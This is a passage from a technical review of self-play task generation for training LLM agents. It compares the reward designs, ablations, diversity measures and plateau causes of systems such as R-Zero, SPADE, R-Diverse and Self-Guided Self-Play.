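AgentEvolver needs more help from the developer. Zhai and colleagues wrote two documents for each environment, a profile of what it contains and a statement of preferences about the tasks. The system then produces tasks in five steps:

1. It gives the explorer the *environment profile*, which lists the kinds of things in the environment, their attributes and what can be done with them. For the shop, an order would be one kind of thing, its status and payment method would be attributes, and cancelling and returning would be operations.
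2. The explorer looks around broadly, then in depth. In AppWorld, it took three steps to sample different parts of the environment and seventeen to follow up what looked promising. During the second phase it sees only its recent observations, which is supposed to stop it settling into one pattern of behaviour.
3. A model condenses the session into actions and results, combines these with the stated preferences and writes a task with its reference solution.
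4. The system discards tasks that share too many words with an existing task, and compares numerical representations of their meaning to steer the generator away from near-repeats.
5. It keeps a task only if the reference solution works when replayed.

The developer's preferences cover style and difficulty. The developer describes the style freely, and the system measures difficulty by how many things, attributes and operations a solution involves. In the experiments, every task was supposed to involve two things, three attributes and three operations. In the shop, for example, the agent might have to return Olivia Nguyen's skateboard, change the address on her other order and confirm the refund. That is closer to Fatima Johnson's request than a single return would be. But this requirement makes every task the same size, whereas half the customers in the earlier worked example wanted only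 one return or exchange.

The "user preferences" record what a developer believes about users, and if the developer is wrong, the system will reproduce the mistake in every task. Zhai and colleagues compared training on generated, real and mixed tasks, but they didn't test the task generator without the profile or the preferences, so the contribution of either is unknown. AutoPlay's guidelines have much the same role as the preferences, and performance fell by 11.5 points without them. That is the best available estimate of how much such statements help, although it comes from a different system and benchmark.

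### Working from samples

A developer who can't describe what users want may still have material that shows it. In SPICE, the generator reads a passage from a large collection of documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver gets the question and has to match that answer. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give the generator's reward for a valid question as

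$$R=\exp\left(-\frac{(\operatorname{Var}-0.25)^2}{2\times 0.01}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{Var}$ is the variance of the sampled answers. If answers count as 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the variance peaks at 0.25 when half are right, and the reward is then 1. If only one in ten is right, the reward falls to 0.28. An invalid question earns nothing. The formula rewards difficulty alone, so any resemblance to real questions has to come from the documents.

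Basing tasks on documents keeps them close to real subjects and supplies answers that the generator didn't make up. But documents are weaker evidence of what people ask. A shop's returns policy, for example, states which returns are allowed, but not how many customers want to return something or whether they usually ask for an exchange at the same time.

The closest test of whether SPICE's documents help is a comparison with R-Zero, which uses no outside material, but published figures for the two disagree. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Yu, Liang and colleagues list average scores over nine benchmarks of 55.4 for SPICE and 53.7 for R-Zero. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, list 53.9 and 53.8 for the same model and benchmarks. Both teams took the SPICE scores from other papers. SPICE's advantage could therefore be 1.7 points or only 0.1, and some of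 it may come from answers that are more reliable than a majority vote rather than from more realistic questions.

R-Few, proposed by Yu, Liang and colleagues, shows the generator real questions. They drew 1% or 5% of WebInstruct's 232,000 web-mined questions, a pool of about 2,300 or 11,600 questions with answers. Each time the generator writes a question, its prompt includes between zero and five examples chosen at random from this pool. The prompt encourages it to think freely and not be limited by the examples. When there are none, the generator works without real questions, as in R-Zero, which preserves some open-ended exploration.

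This arrangement shows the generator uncommon kinds of question fairly often. With five examples per prompt, a kind that makes up 2% of the pool appears in about 10% of prompts. The size of the pool matters more. A developer who collected only 30 requests would have a 55% chance of missing a kind that makes up 2% of real requests, and resampling the pool could not recover it. The mix of questions in the pool may also differ from what users ask. For example, questions from the web are a poor guide to what people want from a shop, though they are a reasonable guide to academic benchmarks.

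Yu, Liang and colleagues describe a term that measures how close a generated question is to the human examples, which is meant to keep the generator near them, but the reward formula they print doesn't include it. The formula only favors questions that the solver gets right about half the time and penalizes repetition, so the examples may influence the generator only through the prompt.

Their ablations don't isolate the effect of the examples either, because they remove the generator's training, its initial practice at following long prompts, and the selection of questions by difficulty, but not the examples. With the 5% pool, R-Few averages 56.7 on the nine benchmarks, three points more than R-Zero, but its solver also trains directly on the human questions, with extra weight, and R-Zero's doesn't. A version that kept the solver's human data but removed the examples from the generator's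 prompts would separate the two effects.

One experiment shows that the choice of sample affects which subjects a model improves in. Yu, Liang and colleagues drew the pool from one subject at a time and tested the trained models on about fourteen fields of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Data from a field tended to help that field most. Mathematics data helped broadly, and mathematics and physics were strongly linked, as were business and economics. A developer can therefore use a sample to direct training, but the model may improve less in subjects the sample omits.

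The most direct way to make training resemble the target is to include target tasks. When Zhai and colleagues train on a mixture in which a share $\lambda$ of the tasks is generated, they also multiply the advantages from those tasks by 0.5, so that they move the model's weights only half as far. The effective share of generated tasks is then

$$\lambda'=\frac{0.5\,\lambda}{(1-\lambda)+0.5\,\lambda}$$

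In an even mixture, halving the weight of generated tasks reduces their share of the total weight from half to a third. If nine in ten tasks are generated, their share is still 82%, so the correction does little for a developer with few real tasks. The scaling also halves the influence of every generated task, whether it is a realistic return request or the prime-number one.

Adding real tasks to generated ones raised scores on BFCL by 16.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter agent and 12.7 for the 14-billion one. On AppWorld, the larger agent gained 4.1 points and the smaller one lost 1.4. Real tasks helped much more on BFCL, perhaps because the generated tasks there resembled the real ones less closely. The real tasks may also have come with more reliable rewards than the judge's, which would have helped even if the generated and real tasks were identical.

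### Practising what went wrong

The solver's mistakes can also guide the generator. Wei and colleagues built DiagEvo to work this way and describe it as needing no outside tasks, examples or documents. It trains models on mathematics questions, with answers decided by majority vote. A separate model, the *diagnostician*, compares each failed attempt with one that agreed with the majority and finds where their reasoning first differs. It records this as a general cause of error, without the question's numbers or wording.

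In one case, the task was to solve $\log_2(x-1)+\log_2(x-5)=3$. The algebra gives $x=3\pm2\sqrt3$, but the logarithms are both defined only when $x>5$, so only the larger value is a solution. One attempt checked this and another didn't. The diagnostician recorded the cause as not checking the domain after an algebraic step, and the system filed it under the broader skill of checking conditions.

Each cause is either *active*, meaning the generator should write questions about it, or *mastered*. The system chooses active causes in proportion to how many failures it has traced to them. Where possible, the generator combines the active cause with a mastered one from the same skill. For the logarithm error, it wrote a question that also required checking whether a well-known inequality can hold with equality. The system marks a cause as mastered when the solver's answers to questions about it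 agree often enough. Average agreement on the domain-checking questions rose from 48% to 66% and then to 75%, above the 70% threshold.

Some questions don't target any recorded cause. The probability of writing such a free question in the next round is

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\frac{1}{1+F_t/(kF_1)}$$

where $F_t$ is the number of failures currently attached to active causes, $F_1$ is that number after the first round, and $k$ sets the balance. With $k=1$, half the questions are free if $F_t$ equals $F_1$, and 80% are free once $F_t$ has fallen to a quarter of it. The generator spends less time on old mistakes as the solver stops making them.

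On an 8-billion-parameter model, the full DiagEvo method averaged 72.3% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.5% using only free questions and 70.1% using only targeted questions. The memory of causes therefore added 2.8 points when targeted questions were mixed with free ones, but only 0.6 when they replaced them. R-Zero scored 67.8%, so DiagEvo keeps more than a third of its advantage over R-Zero without the memory.

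The memory contains information about the solver, so it makes practice resemble real tasks only to the extent that the solver makes the same mistakes on both. This is plausible for a general habit like skipping a check. The diagnostician also sees only questions the generator has written. If no generated shop task asked for several changes, the memory could never record that the solver stops after the first one. Free questions may eventually fill such a gap, but nothing directs them to it.

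A recorded failure may also be a correct attempt, because the majority answer can be wrong. On 200 questions with answers checked by people, the full method's majority answers were right 75% of the time after five rounds. When the majority is wrong, the diagnostician may treat a correct attempt as the error, and the generator may then produce tasks that train the solver to do the opposite. "Mastered" likewise means that the solver's answers agree with each other, and they may still be wrong.

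Wei and colleagues did use some information about the target in their experiments. They used 600 labelled questions from existing datasets to tune the settings and decide which round's model to keep. They didn't use these questions as training tasks, but a developer with no real tasks couldn't tune settings or select a model this way.

### Variety and resemblance

Most of these systems also try to make their tasks diverse by discarding repeats, exploring new states and penalising similar questions. Diversity helps with coverage, because an agent gets no practice at kinds of task that never appear. But a diverse set of tasks can still be very different from what users want.

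In the earlier worked example, customers made three kinds of request, with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose one generator spreads its tasks evenly over these three kinds, and another spreads them evenly over ten kinds, seven of which no customer wants. The second is more diverse by any usual measure, but its total variation distance from the customers' mix is 0.7, compared with 0.17 for the first. Removing duplicates can have a similar effect. If thousands of customers ask to return one item in nearly the same words, a filter that keeps a single copy makes the most common request as rare as one made only once. Deduplication discards the true frequencies, though a developer who knows them can restore them by training on some tasks more often.

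Mai and colleagues measured variety and resemblance separately. For variety, they took each generated task and calculated its average similarity to its nearest neighbours in the generated set, so a lower figure means less repetition. For resemblance, they used a relative energy distance between the original tasks $X$ and the generated tasks $Y$:

$$\mathrm{ED}_{\text{rel}}=\frac{2\,\bar d(X,Y)-\bar d(X,X)-\bar d(Y,Y)}{\bar d_X}$$

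Here $\bar d$ is the average distance between the vectors that represent two tasks, one drawn from each set, and $\bar d_X$ is the average distance between two different original tasks. The measure is zero when the two sets have the same distribution.

| Environment | Concept pool | Tasks that passed the check | Repetition | Distance from original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | No | 62% | 0.648 | 0.044 |
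| AppWorld | Yes | 66% | 0.648 | 0.051 |
| WebShop | No | 17% | 0.678 | 0.121 |
| WebShop | Yes | 21% | 0.557 | 0.343 |

In WebShop, the concept pool made the generated tasks less repetitive and more often feasible. It also almost tripled their distance from the original tasks, although it belongs to the stage that Mai and colleagues designed to keep tasks relevant. They regard the shift as useful because the original tasks occupied a narrow region and the new ones cover more ground. That is a fair defence if real users want more than the benchmark contains, but if the benchmark represents them well, the pool made the training tasks less like what users want. The comparison covers only the tasks, not agents trained on them, so it doesn't show which is true. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the runs with the pool used batches of 20 or 30 steps, so it is somewhat unclear how much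 of the difference the pool caused.

Both kinds of measure can be misleading. The vectors in this comparison come from word counts, so they barely distinguish a cancellation from a return. Diversity scores rise with length, because a longer question contains more distinct pairs of words. Yu, Liang and colleagues found that R-Zero's score on such a measure fell from 35 to below 20 and then recovered, but its questions became much longer during the recovery.

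Matching the mix of categories isn't enough either. Ramrakhya and colleagues found that AutoPlay's tasks and those written without exploration had similar proportions of each category. But within those categories, the tasks written without exploration failed more often, especially when they required the agent to delete, edit or look up something in an app. A task can fit its category and still be impossible, for example if it asks the agent to delete a meeting that doesn't exist.

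## Rewarding difficulty, and how the generated tasks degrade over long runs

A realistic task is useless for training if the solver always succeeds at it or always fails, because GRPO then gives every attempt an advantage of zero. Developers therefore usually reward the generator for tasks of suitable difficulty. The solver learns a lot from these tasks at first, but over longer runs generators often settle on tasks that have the right difficulty but don't help the solver with other tasks, and the solver stops improving or gets worse.

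### How often a task teaches anything

Suppose the solver succeeds at a task with probability $s$ on each attempt. A group of $k$ independent attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

$$1-s^k-(1-s)^k$$

| Success rate | Mixed groups with 8 attempts | Mixed groups with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.90 | over 0.99 |
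| 50% | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

In a batch of 32 tasks with eight attempts each, about 11 tasks contribute to the update if the solver succeeds 5% of the time, and nearly all of them do if it succeeds half the time. More attempts per task also help, but going from 8 to 64 takes eight times as much compute.

The solver can also improve faster on tasks of medium difficulty. If its success rate rises with skill along an S-shaped logistic curve, the slope at success rate $s$ is $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 5%. A small gain in skill then raises success about five times as much on the medium task as on the hard one. A task's *learnability* is how much the solver could improve at it, which researchers usually estimate from the success rate. Learnability doesn't indicate whether that improvement would help with any other task.

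### What the generator's reward favours

In Absolute Zero, the solver attempts each puzzle several times, and Zhao and colleagues calculate the generator's reward from the average success $\bar s$:

$$r_{\text{AZ}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar s=0 \text{ or } \bar s=1\\ 1-\bar s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

R-Zero's reward, in the notation of Yu, Liang and colleagues, is

$$r_{\text{RZ}}=1-2\left|\bar s-\tfrac12\right|-\lambda P_{\text{rep}}$$

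where $P_{\text{rep}}$ is a penalty for repetition and $\lambda$ is its weight. Because R-Zero relies on majority votes, $\bar s$ is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. The simplest version of Language Self-Play uses $-\bar s$ when the solver's rewards are 1 or 0. The table leaves out the repetition penalty.

| Successes (or matching answers) in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Language Self-Play |
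|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Training compares tasks with each other, so only differences within a column matter. R-Zero gives the highest reward to questions on which half the answers agree, Absolute Zero to puzzles the solver has solved only once, and Language Self-Play to queries the solver always fails.

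Absolute Zero's preference for hard puzzles depends on how many attempts the solver makes at each one. If the true success rate is $s$ and there are $n$ attempts, the generator's expected reward is $(1-s)-(1-s)^n$. This is highest at a success rate of about 26% with eight attempts and about 6% with 64. Estimating the success rate from more attempts therefore pushes the generator towards harder puzzles, because the solver is less likely to fail every attempt at a hard puzzle, which would earn the generator nothing.

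Language Self-Play's simplest reward does not discourage impossible requests. Kuba and colleagues limit such requests with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the examples they print still become more extreme. After 500 iterations, the generator produced a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms approach project work. After 1,000, it produced a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a scuba tank holding 12 litres of air. After 1,500, it produced a request for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters.

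In some of Kuba and colleagues' experiments, the game eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver answered most queries in Python whether or not that helped. The full method therefore adds a quality score to both roles' rewards. The starting model assigns this score, giving up to seven points for qualities such as a clear instruction or a response that covers the core of the question. Kuba and colleagues found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

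### Levelling off when the tasks stay good

Progress can also slow even when nothing is wrong with the tasks. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which the questions come from outside. In each round, the model answers $n$ questions once each, a checker keeps the correct answers, and the model trains to imitate them. Under the theory's assumptions, a single round with unlimited questions would make the model perfect. This does not happen in practice, so the paper derives guarantees for a limited number of questions.

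They assume that the checker makes no mistakes and that training chooses from a finite set of possible models, one of which reproduces the accepted answers exactly. They also assume that the model isn't hopeless at a large part of the questions: for all but a small share $\gamma$ of them, its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of its average. If the model now succeeds at a rate $x$, then with high probability its success rate after the next round is at least

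$$F(x)=1-\gamma-\frac{B}{\sqrt{x-\varepsilon}}$$

Both $B$ and $\varepsilon$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. $B$ also depends on the number of possible models, and $\varepsilon$ accounts for chance variation in how many answers the checker accepts.

The current success rate appears under the square root because a better model produces more training data, and this feedback loop sustains improvement. Out of 1,000 questions, a model that is right 10% of the time gets about 100 examples to imitate, and one that is right 60% of the time gets about 600.

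Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.05, $B$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible. A model that starts at 10% is guaranteed to reach at least 32% after one round, and 60%, 69% and 71% after the next three. The guarantee never exceeds 71%, because a model that already answers most questions correctly gains few new examples. If the model starts below about 5%, it produces too few correct answers for the guarantee to rise at all. Four times as many questions would halve $B$ and widen the range over which the guarantee rises from 5–71% to about 1–84%. These limits apply only to the theoretical guarantee, and a real model may do better.

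The theory also compares two ways to order questions of several difficulty levels. An easy-to-hard curriculum spends one round on each level, while the alternative spends the same number of rounds on an even mix. Both resulting models are tested on the even mix. Liu, Dong and colleagues assume that the levels have the same order of difficulty for every model near the starting point, and that the ratio between a model's success on neighbouring levels stays within a fixed range. Under these assumptions, the curriculum has the better guarantee when the starting model is able enough, each round has enough questions and the steps between levels are moderate.

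Large steps in difficulty interrupt the feedback loop. With the same figures as before, suppose the model has reached 60% on one level. If it succeeds half as often on the next level, it starts at 30%, and one round raises that to at least 58%. If it succeeds an eighth as often, it starts at 7.5%, and one round raises that to at least 22%. Very small steps also help little, because the levels are then nearly the same and their order hardly matters. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that simulations and experiments, including some on school arithmetic, fit these predictions.

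The theory assumes that every level belongs to the final test, so progress on any level counts. For an agent that writes its own tasks, this is the most uncertain part, because the generator may give the solver harder and harder tasks that no user would set. A generator that keeps the success rate at one half also keeps the number of correct answers roughly constant, which removes the growth in training data that the feedback loop depends on.

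### Tasks of the right difficulty that don't help

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied what generators do over much longer runs. It used theorem proving in Lean, whose compiler checks every proof, so errors in the reward were not a concern. The goal was to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed target set of 3,323, mostly translated automatically from written mathematics problems.

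Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), has three roles. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already learned to write Lean proofs. Each round goes as follows:

1. For each target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the generator reads the theorem and writes a simpler one that might help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every generated theorem, and the compiler checks them.
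3. The *Guide*, which does not learn during the run, compares each generated theorem with its target and scores it.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The generator trains on the product of two rewards:

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ resembles Absolute Zero's reward. It is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch, and $1-\bar s$ otherwise. For $R_{\text{guide}}$, the Guide rates the theorem's relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and notes whether it has unnecessary premises (1) or not (0). Then

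$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\big(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the score zero.

Suppose the solver proves a generated theorem in two of eight attempts, so $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0.75. If the theorem's relevance is 4 and its conclusion is a single clear statement with no unnecessary premises, the Guide's score is 7 and the product is 5.25. If the conclusion is instead a long list of unrelated alternatives, the Guide's score is 0 and so is the product, even though the difficulty is the same. If the two scores were added instead of multiplied, this theorem would still earn 0.75.

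In fewer than 80 rounds, SGS proved more of the targets than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone was projected ever to prove. Bailey and colleagues made that projection by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of targets proved so far. The fitted limit was 67.1% for SGS, which they describe as 7% higher than for reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts at each target. But by then the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target it was still working on, and had trained on the results.

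SGS proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the reinforcement-learning run never proved, which suggests that training on the generated theorems helped it solve problems that direct practice could not. The comparison is somewhat unfair because SGS had about 8 million attempts and reinforcement learning about 4 million. Bailey and colleagues also chose these problems because one run had failed to prove them, so a second run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have proved a few too.

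They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | What happened to the generated theorems | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Stayed similar to the targets in length and form | Fitted limit of 67.1% |
| No Guide | More of them were usable, but they became long and convoluted | Fitted limit of 65.5% |
| Generator frozen | The solver soon mastered them | Fewer than without the Guide, more than reinforcement learning |
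| No Guide, and generator not shown the targets | Many were difficult but provable | No better than reinforcement learning |

The version that didn't show the generator any targets is the clearest evidence that tasks can be learnable without being useful. Its generator produced many theorems of the right difficulty, but the solver trained on them proved no more targets than it would have without them.

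Removing only the Guide had a smaller effect, but the generated tasks still degraded. After about 4 million attempts, the generator began to produce far more theorems the solver could learn from. Over 80% of them had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as a target's. To prove "A or B or C", the solver needs to prove only one part. The generator can therefore probably adjust the success rate by putting an easy claim among hard ones, which teaches the solver to search through a list instead of proving anything more difficult.

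The Guide's contribution to the final result is less certain. Its 1.6-point advantage is close to the error of the fitted limits, which had a standard deviation of 1.1% when Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve to random halves of the data. But the version with the Guide was ahead throughout the run, so the projection isn't the only evidence of a difference. The comparisons suggest that most of the benefit came from showing the generator which theorems remained unsolved.

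Freezing the generator prevents it from drifting towards convoluted theorems, since it no longer learns from its reward. But as the solver improved, the frozen generator produced fewer useful theorems, and training gradually became ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. The generator that learned without a Guide produced convoluted theorems but still gave better results than the frozen one.

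The solver can also cause the generator to fail. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which compares attempts within a group as GRPO does, the solver's entropy (how varied its outputs are) fell rapidly. A solver with very low entropy gives almost the same answer every time, so it tends to succeed in all eight attempts at a theorem or in none. The formula for mixed groups then gives a probability near zero for every theorem, even if the solver proves half of them. The generator got almost no reward and did not learn, and the projected limit was essentially the same as for CISPO without generated theorems. With the solver's original training method, entropy stayed stable.

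The experiment provides little evidence about agents with no real tasks to practise on. Bailey and colleagues supplied the target theorems, tried to prove them in every round, and measured success on the same theorems. A theorem counted as solved once any attempt had succeeded. This is a sensible measure for proving a particular list of theorems, but it doesn't show whether the solver got better at theorems outside the list.

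People also contributed to the Guide. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, and changed the Guide's instructions to mark down the faults they found, such as long lists of alternatives. They expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the solver improves. Lean's compiler is the verifier here, but for tasks in a shop, the generator would also have to write the verifier.

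### Two ways to look diverse

R-Zero's repetition penalty is meant to keep questions varied. R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by how many words and phrases they share, and each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a generator can keep this penalty low while repeatedly giving the solver the same practice.

One problem is the *local diversity illusion*. The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so a generator can repeat the previous round's questions without being penalized. The other is the *surface diversity illusion*, in which questions with different wording require the same reasoning. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits may lead to the same equations as one about the wheels of different vehicles.

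R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier questions and adds a penalty for resembling them:

$$P=\tfrac12\,[\,m_{\max}-0.5\,]_+ + \tfrac12\,[\,m_{\text{mean}}-0.25\,]_+$$

Here $m_{\max}$ is the new question's similarity to the closest earlier question, $m_{\text{mean}}$ is its average similarity to all earlier questions, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. If $m_{\max}$ is 0.9 and $m_{\text{mean}}$ is 0.35, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. That is half the maximum difficulty reward, which is 0.5 in this system's version of R-Zero's reward.

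To compare reasoning instead of wording, the system uses a separate coding model to turn each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names. Another model converts each program into a vector, and the system compares the vectors. Earlier questions make up 30% of the solver's training set so that it doesn't forget what it learned from them.

Li and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for five rounds. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

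| Model | Before training | R-Zero, best round | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

R-Zero's smaller model lost almost all of its gains, while R-Diverse improved in every round. The smaller model scored 49.6 without the memory penalty and the revisited questions, and 50.5 without the comparison of reasoning.

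GPT-4o initially judged 71% of R-Zero's new questions to be repeats of earlier ones, and this share later rose to 84%. For R-Diverse, the share fell from 59% to 53%. Its solver kept improving even though more than half of the questions were still repeats, so a moderate amount of repetition evidently doesn't stop progress.

Li and colleagues also tested each round's solver on 200 questions from each round. Each generator's questions were about equally hard for the solver it had trained against, which answered between 47% and 51% correctly. But on the first round's questions, the success rate rose from 47.5% before training to 60.5% after five rounds, and on the fifth round's questions it rose from 39.0% to 50.5%. Retesting on the same questions therefore shows improvement that is not visible in the success rate on new ones.

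The solver trained for only 75 steps, 15 in each of five rounds, so the results show that R-Diverse avoids R-Zero's early decline, but not that it would keep improving for hundreds of steps. The method also depends on code as a common form for different questions, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may not work in subjects that are hard to formalise.

### Comparing attempts with and without a hint

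A success rate of zero can mean that a task is impossible or just that it is too hard for now. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate these cases with a hint. One model writes a complete environment as a Python program, with its own rules, states and rewards, together with a hint of a few sentences. The same model then plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it for the comparison. The generator's reward is based on the difference in average reward:

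$$\text{regret}(e)=\bar r(e\mid\text{hint})-\bar r(e)$$

This measure of regret adapts the idea behind PAIRED, using the solver's hinted attempts in place of a second solver. For one generated task about audio, the average reward was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, so the regret was 0.35. Regret is near zero when the solver fails both with and without the hint, or succeeds in both cases.

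In practice, regret makes up only 40% of the generator's reward. The other 60% depends on the success rate without the hint and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%. Liu, Yu and colleagues also supply the generator with documents from a collection of 15,000 and examples from a memory of environments that previously had high regret.

Neither part of the reward guarantees that the solver can learn from the environment. Suppose a shop agent has to guess which of two orders a customer means, and the hint reveals that customers in this environment always mean the older one. The agent succeeds half the time without the hint and every time with it. This task would score highly on both parts even if the agent could not discover that fact without the hint. The prompt forbids hints that give the exact answer, but a hint can disclose a hidden fact without giving the exact answer.

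In the main experiments, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on generated games for 400 steps. The table gives its average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. None of these benchmarks were used in training.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
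| SPADE with documents, but with no memory and an untrained generator | 40.5 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Fixed collection of 400 environments built by people | 53.0 |

For each altered version of SPADE, Liu, Yu and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, so the scores are probably a little too high. This choice of checkpoint doesn't affect the main pattern, in which the versions without memory or documents peaked early and then declined, while the full version still performed well late in training.

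Without the documents, the generator eventually wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. It produced only 4 effectively different environments per hundred by a standard measure of diversity, compared with 68 for the full method. But diversity alone was not enough to improve the solver. The version with documents, no memory and an untrained generator scored 70 on the same measure, yet its solver ended up almost ten points worse than before training.

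The hint's contribution is hard to isolate. Training with an alternative reward, which favours environments where the success rate is far from the recent average for the same skill, gave a score of 55.9. But this alternative can reward tasks the solver always completes or never completes, so the comparison shows only that combining regret with a target success rate works better than a fairly crude measure. In the smaller models (4 and 8 billion parameters), the measured regret was often negative because the hints misled the solver, and SPADE treats negative regret as zero. These models still gained 5.2 and 5.7 points, so something other than regret must account for much of their improvement.

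Late in training, even in the full version, the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the environments. The rest were too easy, too hard or invalid. A method can evidently improve a model although many of the environments it generates are of little use.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also generated environments in which the agent calls tools to carry out a series of user instructions. The 30-billion-parameter model improved on three tool-use benchmarks, from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench, a successor to Tau-Bench. They note that the gains were largest on benchmarks most similar in structure to the generated environments. The generator was never given benchmark tasks, but people had designed its prompt to produce tasks of the same general type.

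### Do the proposed causes compete or combine?

These studies attribute plateaus to different causes. Liu, Dong and colleagues point to the limited supply of new correct answers, Bailey and colleagues to convoluted tasks and low entropy, and Li and colleagues to hidden repetition. Yu, Liang and colleagues point to tasks becoming narrower and to "concept drift", in which a model reinforces its own mistakes because nothing outside the loop corrects them. The base model's limits could also cause a plateau.

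The easy-to-hard theory explains scores that rise more and more slowly, but not R-Zero's fall from 49.1 to 42.9, so something must have made the later training harmful. Wrong labels could be the cause, since R-Zero relies on majority votes. R-Diverse also uses majority votes but improved through all five rounds, so voting alone doesn't make a decline inevitable in that time. Label errors can make self-play worse, and J-Zero's ten rounds of improvement suggest that a better judge helps. But tasks can degrade without label errors, as they did in Lean, where the generator's tasks became convoluted even though the compiler rejects every false proof.

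Several of the causes could also trigger one another. If the generator keeps producing the same questions, the solver may learn to answer them the same way every time, and its entropy falls. Fewer groups then contain both outcomes, so the generator has less to learn from. To recover its reward, it may have to combine familiar questions into awkward ones that the solver gets right only some of the time. Each step is plausible, but only the effect of low entropy on the generator is supported by a direct experiment.

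R-Diverse's results fit the idea that the causes overlap. Its score fell by 3.0 points without the memory penalty and revisited questions, and by 2.1 without the comparison of reasoning. R-Zero, which has none of these features, was 9.7 points behind R-Diverse after five rounds. If the altered versions of R-Diverse also ran for five rounds, either remedy alone was enough to prevent most of the collapse. Li and colleagues' two illusions would then be partly interchangeable causes of it.

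SPADE's results suggest that some of the requirements can't substitute for one another. A generator with documents but no training or memory produced varied environments that weren't useful, while one with training and memory but no documents ended up repeating a maze. Similarly, Bailey and colleagues found that a generator trained with a Guide did better than either a frozen generator or one trained on difficulty alone.

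The successful remedies also bring in information from outside the loop. SGS had target theorems and a human-tuned Guide, SPADE had 15,000 documents, and R-Diverse used a separate coding model to compare questions. This makes it hard to tell whether a remedy worked because it corrected a failure or because it gave the generator new information. One way to find out would be to train the same model for the same number of steps with each remedy alone, with the remedies combined, and with the outside material but no change to the reward.

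## Measured transfer to real tasks and to other environments

An agent's training tasks can stay varied and its scores on them can rise without the agent becoming more useful to its users. Tests on human-written tasks can show whether training made it more useful, but these tests differ considerably in what they can establish.

### What a good test needs

Measuring transfer requires test tasks that people wrote and that the developer did not use to train the agent, tune its settings or choose which version to keep. The final score should not come from the judge that gave the rewards during training.

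Besides the comparison with the untrained model, the result needs a comparison with the same model after similar training on real tasks, which shows how much improvement was available. With both figures, a developer can work out what share of the available gain the generated tasks delivered:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{score after generated tasks}-\text{untrained score}}{\text{score after real tasks}-\text{untrained score}}$$

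Suppose a shop agent satisfies 20% of customers before training, 50% after training on real requests and 40% after training on generated ones. The gain is 30 points from real requests and 20 from generated ones, so the share is two thirds. The share can exceed 1, since the agent may learn less from a small set of real tasks, or from one it nearly always fails, than from a large set of generated ones. The share is unreliable when neither kind of training helps much, because it is then a ratio of two small, noisy differences.

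Test sets for agents are often small enough for chance to matter. If an agent succeeds half the time, one attempt at each of 100 tasks gives a score with a standard error of five percentage points. Repeating every task reduces the error from luck in the attempts, but not the error from which tasks happen to be in the test.

### Generated tasks against real ones

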